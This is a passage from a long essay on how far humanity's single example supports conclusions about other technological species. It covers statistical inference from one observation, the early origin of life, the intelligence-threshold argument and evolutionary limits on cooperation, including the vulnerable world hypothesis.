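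Curie reduced the risk further by reporting only that radium chloride forms the same crystals as barium chloride. Some substances crystallize in more than one system, which might have made a simpler claim false. But radium and barium are so similar chemically that if the radium salt had a second crystal form, the barium salt would probably have one too.

Technological species seem more like waxes, which melt at different temperatures, than like samples of bismuth, which all melt at the same one. We define technological species by what they can do, and species with very different bodies, senses and societies might all be able to build a radio. Many facts about humanity could therefore be as particular to us as a melting point of 91°C is to one kind of wax. The facts most likely to apply to other technological species are those that follow from the definition. For example, any species that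 alters its planet must use a lot of energy, whatever it is made of.

In Bayes' rule, this background knowledge enters through q, the probability that a sample would have some feature even if the feature were not universal. Norton shows that n matching samples, if independent, multiply the odds in favor of the universal claim by 1/qⁿ, so a single sample multiplies them by 1/q. For the crystal system of a salt, q is tiny, so one good sample is nearly conclusive. Suppose instead the claim is that all technological species walk on two legs, and that if that claim is false, half of them do. Then q is 1/2, and the human example only doubles the odds. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 99 would end at 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 percent.

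Norton considers this an objection to Bayesian analysis, because the formula cannot supply q and chemists never used such a number. A Bayesian could reply that the formula at least identifies what we need to know. Both agree that the strength of the inference comes from knowing how much the feature varies.

### What statistics gets from one observation

People usually learn how much something varies by measuring several cases. Statisticians estimate the variance of a population by summing the squared distances of the observations from their average and dividing by one less than the number of observations. With one observation, this gives zero divided by zero. The standard confidence interval for the population's average, which depends on that estimate, becomes infinitely wide.

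For yes-or-no questions there is a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every value of an unknown success rate is equally probable at first, then after s successes in n independent trials the probability of success in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no trials, Laplace's formula gives 1/2, the average of its prior. One success in one trial raises this to 2/3, but the underlying success rate is still very uncertain, with a 95 percent probability that it lies between 16 and 99 percent. The result also depends on the prior. Another standard prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives 3/4 after the same success.

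That last case applies to how technological species end, because humanity's lifetime is unfinished and the number of completed trials is zero. Our first century of survival provides a little evidence, but otherwise the formula returns the opinion we began with.

It is nevertheless possible to calculate a finite interval for a population's average from one measurement. The engineer Robert Machol discovered this in the 1960s. Carlos Rodríguez, in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, explains the method. Before making the measurement x, choose any number a. The interval is

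x ± t × |x − a|

where t is a constant that depends on the confidence you want and on the shape of the population. If the population follows a normal distribution, t = 5 gives at least 90 percent confidence, and *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) puts the constant for 95 percent at about 10. Herbert Robbins extended the result to every symmetric distribution with a single peak. The confidence is then at least 1 − 1/(1 + t), so 90 percent requires t = 9 and 95 percent requires t = 19.

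The method works because the interval misses the true average only if x is more than t times as far from that average as from a. For that to happen, x must fall in a narrow band around a. If a is close to the average, the band is very narrow. If a is far away, the band is wider but lies where observations are rare. Either way, x is unlikely to fall in it.

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. If we choose a = 0 and t = 9, the 90 percent interval for the average time on all planets that produce one runs from minus 36 to plus 45 billion years. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, so this interval is useless. If we had instead set a to an advance guess of 5 billion years, the interval would run from zero to 9 billion, but the apparent improvement comes from the guess. The interval contains a whatever the measurement is. Rodríguez remarks that the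 best choice of a is our best prior guess, and jokes that Bayesianism seems to be "sneaking in".

Rodríguez also derives an upper limit on the spread of a normal population, contrary to the common belief that one observation cannot limit it. With a = 0, the standard deviation is below 17 times the size of the measurement with at least 95 percent confidence. For the arrival of technology, that limit is about 77 billion years. A lower limit above zero requires prior knowledge of how far the average could be from a, because a single observation cannot otherwise rule out a population whose members are almost identical.

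All these results depend on the assumption that the observation is a random draw from the population. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to this assumption on his blog in 2016, in an exchange with Fergus Simpson about Simpson's estimates of the size of aliens and their planets. Simpson's calculation requires us to be a random sample of intelligent creatures. Gelman asked why one should sample creatures instead of molecules, cells, families or societies, and complained, "He's got an urn model but there ain't no urn". Simpson answered that he had no idea how he had come to be in one particular body, so he regarded every conscious mind as equally likely to have been his. His answer explains why he finds the assumption natural, but it doesn't identify any process that did the sampling.

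The cosmologist David Hogg objected in the same exchange that one data point leaves a very broad likelihood, so Simpson's prior largely determines the shape of the result. Hogg also asked why Simpson had not used Mars, which lies near enough to the Sun's habitable zone to count as a planet without intelligent life. Simpson replied that intelligent life is probably so rare that one more empty planet adds little information. A reader of the blog suggested that we can learn more about the possible sizes of animals from gravity, heat loss and the strength of materials than from any sampling argument. These physical limits apply to aliens whether or not humans are typical.

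### Life's early start

The origin of life is the single example from which scientists have tried hardest to learn. Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and microfossils show that life existed by about 3.5 billion years ago. Carbon in zircon crystals may be evidence of life 4.1 billion years ago, though its biological origin is disputed. A genetic study published in 2024 estimated that the last common ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago. Life therefore seems to have started quickly, which suggests that it starts easily.

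The objection is that humans took a long time to evolve. If intelligence usually needs billions of years, only planets where life began early will produce intelligent beings before becoming uninhabitable. We would then find that life began early on Earth even if life usually starts late or not at all.

A simple calculation shows how much this selection effect weakens the evidence. Suppose the origin of life is slow, in the sense that it normally takes much longer than the time T for which a planet is habitable. Suppose evolution also includes some later steps that are just as slow, and let k be the total number of slow steps, including the origin of life. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they will be scattered at random through the habitable period, as with Hanson's locks. The chance that the earliest of k random moments falls within the first t years is 1 − (1 − t/T)ᵏ.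 If life starts easily, an early start is nearly certain. The likelihood ratio in favor of an easy start is therefore about

1 / [1 − (1 − t/T)ᵏ].

The table assumes that Earth is habitable for 5.3 billion years, from the first oceans until about 0.9 billion years from now.

| Earliest evidence of life | Longest time life took to start | No later slow steps | One later slow step | Eight later slow steps |
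|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils | 0.94 billion years | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Carbon in zircon | 0.31 billion years | 17 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Age of the common ancestor | 0.21 billion years | 25 | 13 | 3.3 |

One later slow step cuts the ratio roughly in half, and eight remove most of it. The ratio still stays above 1, so the early start remains slight evidence for an easy origin.

The figures for one later step are close to those of the astronomer David Kipping, who has made the most detailed recent analyses. In 2020 Kipping treated the speed of evolution after the origin of life as another unknown to infer. Using the microfossils, he found odds of at least about 3 to 1 in favor of a rapid origin, and about 9 to 1 if the carbon in the zircon came from living things. In 2025 he used the new date for the common ancestor and raised the odds to 13 to 1. Kipping's model treats everything between the first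 life and intelligence as a single random step. If Hanson is right that this period contained several very hard steps, the odds should be lower. Kipping also cautions that Earth's early conditions may be rare, so a rapid origin here does not show that life is common in the universe.

A likelihood ratio must still be combined with a prior. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner showed in 2012 that the prior can dominate the answer, because life's early start is compatible with a very low natural rate of origin. If each factor of ten in that rate is equally probable and three of them count as fast, the result depends on how many count as slow. With three slow factors of ten, the odds start even, and a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of an easy origin to 90 percent. With 22, the same evidence brings it to 55 percent, and with 100, to only 21 percent. We would need to know how chemistry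 produces life to decide where the range should end. Finding a second, independent origin of life would also help, because we could exist without finding one.

Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal*, criticize Spiegel and Turner for depending on arbitrary limits in their prior. They try to avoid such limits by treating humanity's history as a random outcome and using Gott's rule to estimate how long our radio era will last. They calculate that about one Sun-like star in a hundred million now hosts a civilization transmitting radio waves, and conclude that a candidate signal from the direction of Alpha Centauri could not have come from one. But as they note, their result is close to what we get by dividing the 132 years humans had used radio by the age of the Sun. The calculation mostly converts our own history into a frequency for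 other stars. It assumes that the timing of one case is a fair guide to the rest, which is what we are trying to find out.

Baak and Snoek put a lower limit of 0.051 on n, the expected number of detectable civilizations in the observable universe. The consequences of this limit depend on what else one believes. Baak and Snoek start from the wide ranges of Sandberg and colleagues, which they reconstruct as giving a 26 percent chance that n is below 1. Excluding values of n below 0.051 lowers this chance to 2.4 percent. For our Galaxy, the chance that the expected number is below 1 falls less, from 48 to 32 percent.

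The large change for the universe comes from removing an enormous tail of tiny values that the prior allowed in the first place. Anyone who agrees with Carter that our existence is uninformative would not remove it, as Baak and Snoek acknowledge. Even if we do remove it, we learn little about whether we have company. Given that at least one civilization exists, they calculate the probability of at least one more as

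[1 − (1 + n)e⁻ⁿ] / (1 − e⁻ⁿ).

If the number of civilizations follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, the probability that there is more than one, given that there is at least one, is 2.5 percent at the lower limit of n = 0.051, 42 percent at n = 1 and 92.5 percent at n = 4. Baak and Snoek use n = 1 as a baseline, but one observed civilization is compatible with all three values of n.

### Choices and constraints

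The monocultural fallacy is another way of overgeneralizing from a single case. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) gave it that name, but the criticism goes back to Michael Hart in 1975. Hart imagined that the inhabitants of a planet called Vega III had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC. That would explain why they didn't come that year, but cultures change, and the Vegans might have been eager to travel a thousand years later. Even if they never changed, their indifference would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

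Suppose 1,000 species make their choices independently, and each has a 99 percent chance of staying home throughout its history. The chance that all of them stay home is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With only three species, it is 97 percent. The explanation could therefore still hold if very few species have ever existed, but Wright and colleagues point out that assuming this concedes Hart's main conclusion, that intelligent life is rare.

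The calculation fails if something forces all the species to behave in the same way. If interstellar travel were physically impossible, for example, a thousand species would stay home as surely as three. Hart therefore treated physical obstacles as a separate class of explanation and rejected them on different grounds. Wright and colleagues do the same. They note that human probes are already leaving the Solar System, and that at their present speeds they would take about 100,000 years to travel the distance to the nearest stars. They see engineering problems in going faster, but no law of physics that prevents it.

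Self-destruction is harder to classify. Hart's point about changing cultures applies less here, because an extinct species cannot change its behavior. But his point about other species still applies, so a theory that every civilization destroys itself must explain why species with different bodies, politics and histories would all do so. The explanation could be a property of the technology, such as a weapon that is cheap to build and impossible to defend against. A theory based only on human recklessness has the same weakness as one about Vegan tastes.

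Some theories combine a physical constraint with a choice. Colin McInnes proposed a limit on growth that Wright and colleagues call the light cage. A civilization whose use of resources grows exponentially needs an ever larger sphere of space to supply it. If the volume of that sphere grows at a rate g, its edge moves outward at g/3 times its radius, so the edge would have to travel at the speed of light once the radius reached 3c/g. At 1 percent growth a year, this happens at 300 light-years. That limit holds for every species, but McInnes also supposed that a civilization reaching it would either collapse or permanently restrain its growth, and then stop colonizing. Relativity doesn't require this, because the civilization could keep expanding at a slower rate as long as there were new stars to reach.

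Natural selection is another possible source of general constraints. Wright and colleagues observe that anything that reproduces can grow exponentially until something stops it. If some groups within a species are more inclined to spread and pass on that inclination, their descendants will tend to occupy most of the new territory. This makes it even less plausible that everyone would be content to stay home, because a few exceptions could eventually outnumber the rest. But selection acts on whatever variation is available, under local conditions, so it gives us reason to expect pressure toward growth but much less reason to expect any particular human instinct.

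### What physics lets us generalize

Frank and Sullivan suggest a way to learn about other technological species without having observed them. Many of the effects an energy-intensive species has on its planet, including changes to the atmosphere and the water cycle, depend only on physics and chemistry. One could therefore model many such species on different planets and see which histories lead to collapse and which to a long, stable existence. They think this is reasonable if at least 1,000 technological species have ever arisen, because an average lifetime would then be a meaningful quantity. By their count of habitable planets, that requires the chance of a technological species arising on each one to be above about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

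Waste heat is a good example of what such models can rely on. Almost all the energy a civilization uses eventually becomes heat. Wright and colleagues calculate that humanity's energy supply has been doubling about every 30 years, and that at this rate, in about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. If that energy came from sources other than the Sun, Earth would warm by about 50°C and become essentially uninhabitable. Any species confined to a planet faces a similar limit, even if it is much wiser or more cooperative than we are.

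Physics doesn't determine how a species will respond to the feedback. The species might stop growing, move its industry into space or destroy itself by overheating its planet. Frank and Sullivan write only that "many aspects" of the feedback are purely physical, and a model that predicts the average lifetime of technological species must also include assumptions about how they respond to warnings. If a modeler takes those assumptions from human behavior, running the model on a thousand imaginary planets adds no evidence for them. The exercise is useful for separating the planets on which almost any response would be enough from those on which almost none would.

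### A test for a shared cause

Anyone who generalizes from humanity should name the cause that other species are supposed to share with us, show why it must operate elsewhere, and say how much variation it allows. The table applies these requirements to four claims.

| Claim | Shared cause | Why it must hold elsewhere | Variation it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All radium chloride crystallizes like barium chloride | The chemical similarity of the two elements | Every sample contains the same elements | Very little |
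| No species can keep increasing its energy use on one planet | Waste heat | Thermodynamics is the same everywhere | The limit comes sooner or later, and species may respond differently |
| All advanced species lose interest in space | A change of taste | No known reason | A great deal, since tastes differ and change |
| Technological species typically last no more than 500 years | None that Whitmire's calculation requires | Only the assumption that we are typical | Unknown |

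A cause can be so broad that it explains nothing. "Intelligence leads to danger" might be true everywhere, but we can't infer from it how much danger there is or who faces it. Norton also distinguishes between an inference being sound and our knowing that it is sound. Some fact about technology may make all technological species alike in an important way, but until someone establishes that fact, a generalization based on it is a conjecture, however well it fits our own case.

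How much variation among civilizations a claim can allow depends on the claim's purpose. A cause that destroyed 999 out of every 1,000 technological species would justify great alarm about our future, unless we had reason to think ourselves exceptional. But judging by Hanson's numbers for late filters, the same cause could be far too weak to explain the Great Silence.

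## The view that every technological species is barely intelligent enough

Of all human traits, modest intelligence may be the one most likely to have a cause that other technological species share. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). He adds that we fill that role because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

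The argument depends on civilization developing much faster than intelligence evolves. Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* (2018), a blog post that reaches the same conclusion, notes that evolution took about 50 million years to turn the brains of rat-like creatures into those of chimpanzees. People went from the first farms to the first computers in about 10,000 years. A lineage that slowly gains intelligence will therefore probably start a civilization before evolution has made its members much more intelligent than the minimum required.

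The essayist Gwern further concluded that we should not be surprised to find the problems of civilization hard. If our ancestors could have started a civilization with less intelligence, they would have done so earlier, and we would now face the same problems with less ability to solve them. The blog post *How minimal is our intelligence?* sets out to test this conclusion.

This argument relies on a cause that could operate on other planets, unlike the claim that all aliens lose interest in space. Wherever animals learn from one another, knowledge can probably accumulate faster than genes change. We do not know how much faster, or whether intelligence is usually the last requirement a species meets before it develops technology.

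### The size of the overshoot

Suppose a lineage gains ability at a rate r, and that a delay d passes between the time it has enough ability for technology and the time it builds any. Its surplus ability on arrival, or overshoot, is then

overshoot = r × d.

Nobody can test the ability of extinct species, so the calculation has to use brain volume. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 cm³ for *Australopithecus*, three million years ago, and 1,350 to 1,500 cm³ for *Homo sapiens*. Linear growth from 450 to 1,350 cm³ over that time would be 300 cm³ per million years. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, fitted a constant percentage growth rate to 233 fossil skulls from the past 3.2 million years. The rate was 0.416 natural-log units per million years, or about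 4.2 times the standard deviation among individuals.

The table applies both rates to delays of 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, and 300,000 years, roughly the age of the oldest fossils usually assigned to our species.

| Assumed growth | Overshoot after 10,000 years | Overshoot after 300,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 cm³ (0.2%) | 90 cm³ (7%) |
| Steady percentage | 0.4%, or 0.04 standard deviations | 13%, or 1.25 standard deviations |

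The overshoot is negligible with the short delay. With the long delay, about nine in ten people at the end would have larger brains than the average person at the start. Even so, both averages fall well within the range of normal variation.

These are long-run averages, and the growth was uneven. Gingerich finds that brains changed little until two million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Brains have shrunk slightly since then, so the table has the wrong sign for the period since farming began.

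Populations can also change much faster than the long-run rate. Gingerich's typical step from one generation to the next is about 0.15 standard deviations, more than a thousand times the long-run rate per generation. Most of these steps cancel out, but if they all went in the same direction, the average would move by one standard deviation in seven generations, or less than 200 years. A species under strong selection for intelligence during the delay could therefore overshoot by much more than the table suggests.

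Some evidence suggests that growth sped up as our ancestors approached the threshold. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, find that brains grew within each species over time, and grew faster in the more recent ones. They consider this consistent with a feedback in which larger brains favored more complex social life, culture, technology or language, and vice versa. But *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a review of the same kind of fossils, emphasizes long periods without change and questions whether processes within species drove the trend. If the feedback was real, the growth rate r rises near the threshold, where it matters most, and a long delay produces a larger overshoot.

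### Why volume is a poor measure of ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between brain size and general intelligence among living people, and childhood nutrition could account for some of that. If we apply this correlation to the table, the largest overshoot, 1.25 standard deviations of brain volume, becomes about 0.4 standard deviations of intelligence. But the correlation may not hold between populations 300,000 years apart, whose brains could also have differed in organization.

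Comparisons between species have the same problem. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argues that evolution would have taken much less time to produce humans if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools even though its brain, at about 430 cm³, was slightly smaller than that of *Australopithecus*.

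*Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* estimates blood flow from the size of the skull openings that the arteries passed through. Flow rose in proportion to brain volume to the power of 1.41, so a brain three times as large received nearly five times as much blood. If blood flow is a better guide than volume to how much work a brain does, volume understates the change. The table therefore supports the claim that brain size changes little in 10,000 years, but it doesn't show how far humans are above the minimum ability needed for technology.

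### What else technology was waiting for

The choice between 10,000 and 300,000 years depends on when people first had enough ability. A species that looked much like us existed for nearly all of those 300,000 years without building a city. People may have lacked some mental capacity until recently, in which case the overshoot is small, or they may have had the capacity early but lacked something else.

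*How minimal is our intelligence?* favors the second explanation. Cities need a large and predictable supply of food, which in the Fertile Crescent meant grains that people could store for several years. The climate there became suitable when the last glacial period ended about 12,000 years ago. According to the post, nobody built cities in the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, because diet tied people to central Africa. Human brains need a fatty acid that people at first obtained from fish in the lakes and rivers there, and a new gene freed them to live elsewhere only about 80,000 years ago. This part of the argument is weak, because people were already living at Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, about 100,000 years ago.

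People alive today provide better evidence for an early capacity. Some populations began to diverge from the rest more than 100,000 years ago, though they continued to exchange genes. People from every population can learn to run an industrial society, and the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the necessary ability. If the capacity existed 130,000 years ago, Gingerich's long-run rate implies an overshoot in brain size of about half a standard deviation.

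The missing ingredient may have been accumulated knowledge. No individual could invent a steel plough, let alone a radio, without the work of earlier generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population produces more of these lucky exceptions. The average skill changes in each generation by

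−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much copies vary. Skill accumulates only if N is greater than e raised to the power α/β − 0.577. For a skill with α/β = 8, that takes about 1,700 people. For a harder one with α/β = 10, it takes about 12,000.

Henrich used the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped making some tools, including bone ones, after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Other researchers dispute this account and doubt that population size explains the complexity of technology in general. But even if the model is wrong about Tasmania, it illustrates a problem for the threshold argument. A cleverer species would make better copies and could manage with a smaller population, while a less clever one might succeed if it were numerous and well connected.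 The minimum intelligence for technology then depends on population, and presumably also on climate and the available plants and animals.

Intelligence may also have evolved for purposes unrelated to tools. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) discusses whether it arose to solve problems of survival, to attract mates, or through culture. If competition for mates or status drives intelligence, nothing makes it stop increasing at the level that technology requires. For example, an ocean species without hands or fire might become more intelligent than any human by competing with its rivals. Its descendants might move onto land and develop technology millions of years later, with far more intelligence than technology requires.

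However, the biological demands of intelligence support the threshold argument. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its oxygen. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) adds that greater intelligence can slow an animal's maturation, and that learning is less useful when life is short. Evolution is therefore unlikely to maintain a large amount of unused ability, though an animal may use its ability for something other than technology. The argument is strongest for species that met every other requirement for technology before they became intelligent enough, and humans may not be one of them.

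### Other intelligent animals

Some of Earth's other clever animals evolved their intelligence independently. Because of the observation selection effect, our own evolution is weak evidence of how easily intelligence arises. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that nothing guaranteed we would also find intelligence in other branches of the tree of life, so those cases are informative.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the path from a primitive nervous system to the level of ability seen in octopuses, crows and elephants is not extremely improbable, at least on Earth, because separate lineages have reached it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without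 training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and may be comparable to the great apes.

Frank Drake told Charles Lineweaver that the fossil record shows a steady increase in brain size, and that a living world with enough time should produce many intelligent species. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, replies that we notice this trend because we chose the trait in which we are extreme. A plot of nose length over 200 million years would show an equally impressive trend leading to elephants. In most other lineages, relative brain size stayed about the same after they separated from ours.

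Lineweaver denies that dolphins and birds evolved larger brains fully independently of us, even though they did so after their lineages separated from ours. The common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and already had a head, a small brain and some 500 million years of shared genetic history. That history limited how its descendants could change, so some of them were likely to change in the same way. Aliens would not share that history. The objection is even stronger for Whitmire's example of the Neanderthals and weaker for octopuses, though Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that octopuses and humans also inherited neurons from a common ancestor.

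All these animals also stopped well short of technology. Getting from a crow's intelligence to an engineer's could still be very hard, or crows might have the wrong kind of brain to build on, just as a chess program can beat any human without being an early version of a general intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom find that if the hard steps in our evolution were scattered through Earth's history like the times in Hanson's lock example, at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

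The lack of a second technological species on Earth tells us less than it seems to, because the first one may prevent others from appearing. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and, in Shulman and Bostrom's account, drove all other hominids extinct. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) also suggests that humans may have prevented a closely related species with humanlike intelligence from surviving alongside them. It questions whether human intelligence is a separate hard step at all, since other animals have many of its components.

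Earth therefore offers several partly independent examples of tool use and complex learning, but only one of technology. To test the threshold argument directly, we would need to compare the abilities of several species at the time each separately crossed the threshold, which crows and octopuses have not done.

### What follows for a new civilization

If the threshold argument is right, it limits only the biological ability of a species when it first develops technology, not what the species can do later. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom calls human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops, but one that, unlike the speed of light, is not fixed. Schooling, better nutrition, computers and perhaps genetic changes can make a species more capable. If old civilizations exist, their members may be far above the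 threshold.

Even at the start, we can infer little about the threshold for one task from the threshold for another. People who were barely able to invent farming had descendants with similar brains who eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon by accumulating knowledge and dividing the work. Gwern's conclusion holds for problems that require at least about as much ability as starting a civilization, but we have no reason to think that all the important problems do.

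The threshold argument matters for artificial intelligence because it implies that a new technological species will have little more ability than it takes to start a civilization. Suppose that building advanced AI requires a level of ability B, and making it safe requires a level S. Whether S is higher than B depends on the two engineering problems, and the threshold argument provides no information about it. If S is higher, a species that improves gradually will be able to build dangerous AI before it can make it safe, but that is equally true of a species that began with a large surplus of ability. The cleverer species would reach both levels sooner, and the argument doesn't show that the interval between them would be safer. To conclude that technological species are too stupid to survive AI, one would need separate evidence that S is higher than B and that these species will build advanced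 AI before they can make it safe.

### Losing intelligence again

Ability could also decline after a species develops technology. Ćirković's *Permanence* examines an idea from Karl Schroeder's 2002 science fiction novel of the same name. The idea is that intelligence is an adaptation like any other, and a species keeps an adaptation only while it is useful. In the novel, a scientist compares humans in a swamp with crocodiles. Humans could live there with enough machinery, but over thousands or millions of years a war or a system failure would disrupt it, and the crocodiles would take over again because they only need to swim and eat. A species that spread to many planets would gradually adapt biologically to each one, and its descendants would stop needing tools and eventually stop needing to think.

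The paleontologist David Raup had made a related suggestion in 1987, that animals on other planets might evolve radio communication without being intelligent. On this view, technological civilizations are a passing phase between two long periods of ordinary biological life. That would explain the Great Silence without a catastrophe.

Ćirković takes the idea seriously but doubts that the decline is inevitable. A civilization that foresaw it could build layers of safeguards, each taking over if the previous ones failed. Any single safeguard would fail eventually, but the civilization could keep adding new ones. A follow-up paper, *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005), judges the solution "ultimately quite unlikely". Its main objection is that natural selection may stop governing a species once culture and machines take over its development,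 so it is unjustified to assume that evolution will always work as it has so far. Ćirković's later review, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), adds that even if all the billion-year-old civilizations had ended this way, we should still expect to see traces of their largest engineering projects.

The slow pace of evolution supports the first of these objections. If human brains shrank at the rate they grew, their volume would take about 240,000 years to fall by one standard deviation and about three million years to lose the whole increase since *Australopithecus*. Selection could work faster, but probably still slowly enough for a civilization to notice. In the threshold argument, slow evolution keeps a new technological species close to the minimum intelligence, but it would also give the species a long time to change itself by other means.

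## The view that every technological species cooperates badly

Poor cooperation is another human failing that people often attribute to technological species in general. Humans have fought wars for as long as they have kept records, and they are still heating the planet even though nearly all their governments have agreed to limit the warming. There is a serious argument that other species would do no better. Like the threshold argument, it starts from how evolution works.

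### Why selection stops short of the planet

Natural selection needs a population of things that reproduce, pass on their traits, and differ in ways that affect how many descendants they leave. Individual animals meet these conditions, and groups sometimes do, but planets don't. Planets have no offspring, and no planet with peaceful inhabitants ever displaced one with quarrelsome inhabitants. Selection therefore cannot have shaped any species on any world to act as a unit against a danger to its whole planet.

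Competition between groups can make this worse. In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated early human groups and found that generosity toward one's own group and hostility toward outsiders could evolve together, although neither would have spread alone. A species with this kind of history would already be divided into rival groups when it developed technology.

Suppose that two such groups, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous technology or race to build it. In each cell, the first number is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B.

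| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains one unit by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This can happen without either side being stupid or malicious, and nothing in the table is specific to humans.

The result changes if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly. Let p be the chance that there will be another round, and suppose each side holds back until the other races, then races forever. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − p) in total. Cheating brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2p/(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good whenever p is at least 1/2. But this works only if each side can see what the other has done and can still retaliate after a betrayal, so it fails if one side has a weapon that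 destroys the other's ability to retaliate.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, and among billions of people, hundreds would have been willing to destroy a city.

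The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
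- People have a wide and "recognizably human" range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be dangerous because of those few. Other black balls would tempt ordinary, self-interested people. During the Cold War, submarines that an enemy could not find discouraged surprise attacks, because the victim could still strike back. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to strike first out of fear that the other would. A technology could also harm everyone through the combined effect of many small actions, as a more severe form of global warming would.

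Even a species that cooperated perfectly could make a fatal mistake about how its technology works. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His definition of devastation includes the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in economic output lasting over a decade. Most such disasters would leave billions of survivors, so the hypothesis could be true without explaining the Great Silence.

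It is also a hypothesis about humans. Evolution gives some reason to expect self-interest in other species, and some variation in motives, because selection works on variation. But we can't infer from it how many members of another species would be willing to destroy everything. The first two features describe institutions. Bostrom takes these from the present human world, and another species might have replaced them long before it discovered anything dangerous.

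Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts the technology and the psychology into a formula. Let E be the number of individuals or groups able to end a civilization, and P the chance per year that any one of them does so. If they act independently, the average lifetime satisfies

L < 1/(E × P),

and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P). Sotos argues that E will become large everywhere. Any evolved species has genes or something like them, copying errors will cause hereditary diseases, and the wish to cure them will lead to biotechnology that can also kill. For humans, Sotos estimates E from the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median lifetime would be about 39 years. With a chance of one in a hundred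 million, it would be about 390 years.

Half of the remaining civilizations die in each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes only about one in 10²⁴ survives. Sotos notes that this is strong enough for a Great Filter. But the calculation gives every civilization the same E and P and keeps both constant. If one species in a hundred had a P near zero, or developed a good defense early, about one in a hundred would survive however long we waited. It is reasonable to argue that biotechnology is a universal danger, but the strength of the filter depends on P, and the only evidence about P comes from humans.

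### What evolution leaves open

Some animals cooperate far better than humans do. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favors helping a relative when

r × b > c,

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. In the arms race table, holding back costs a group 1 and gives its rival 2, whatever the rival does. If the two players were individual animals, selection would favor holding back when r is above 1/2. Full siblings are exactly at that threshold, and genetically identical individuals, with an r of 1, are well above it.

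This is why the cells of a body work together. A liver cell has no descendants in the next generation, but the body's egg or sperm cells carry the same genes. A termite worker shares as many genes, on average, with a sibling as with its own offspring, so it can pass on just as many of its genes by helping its mother reproduce as by reproducing itself. A technological species descended from such animals might form nations of siblings in which crime and civil war were rare.

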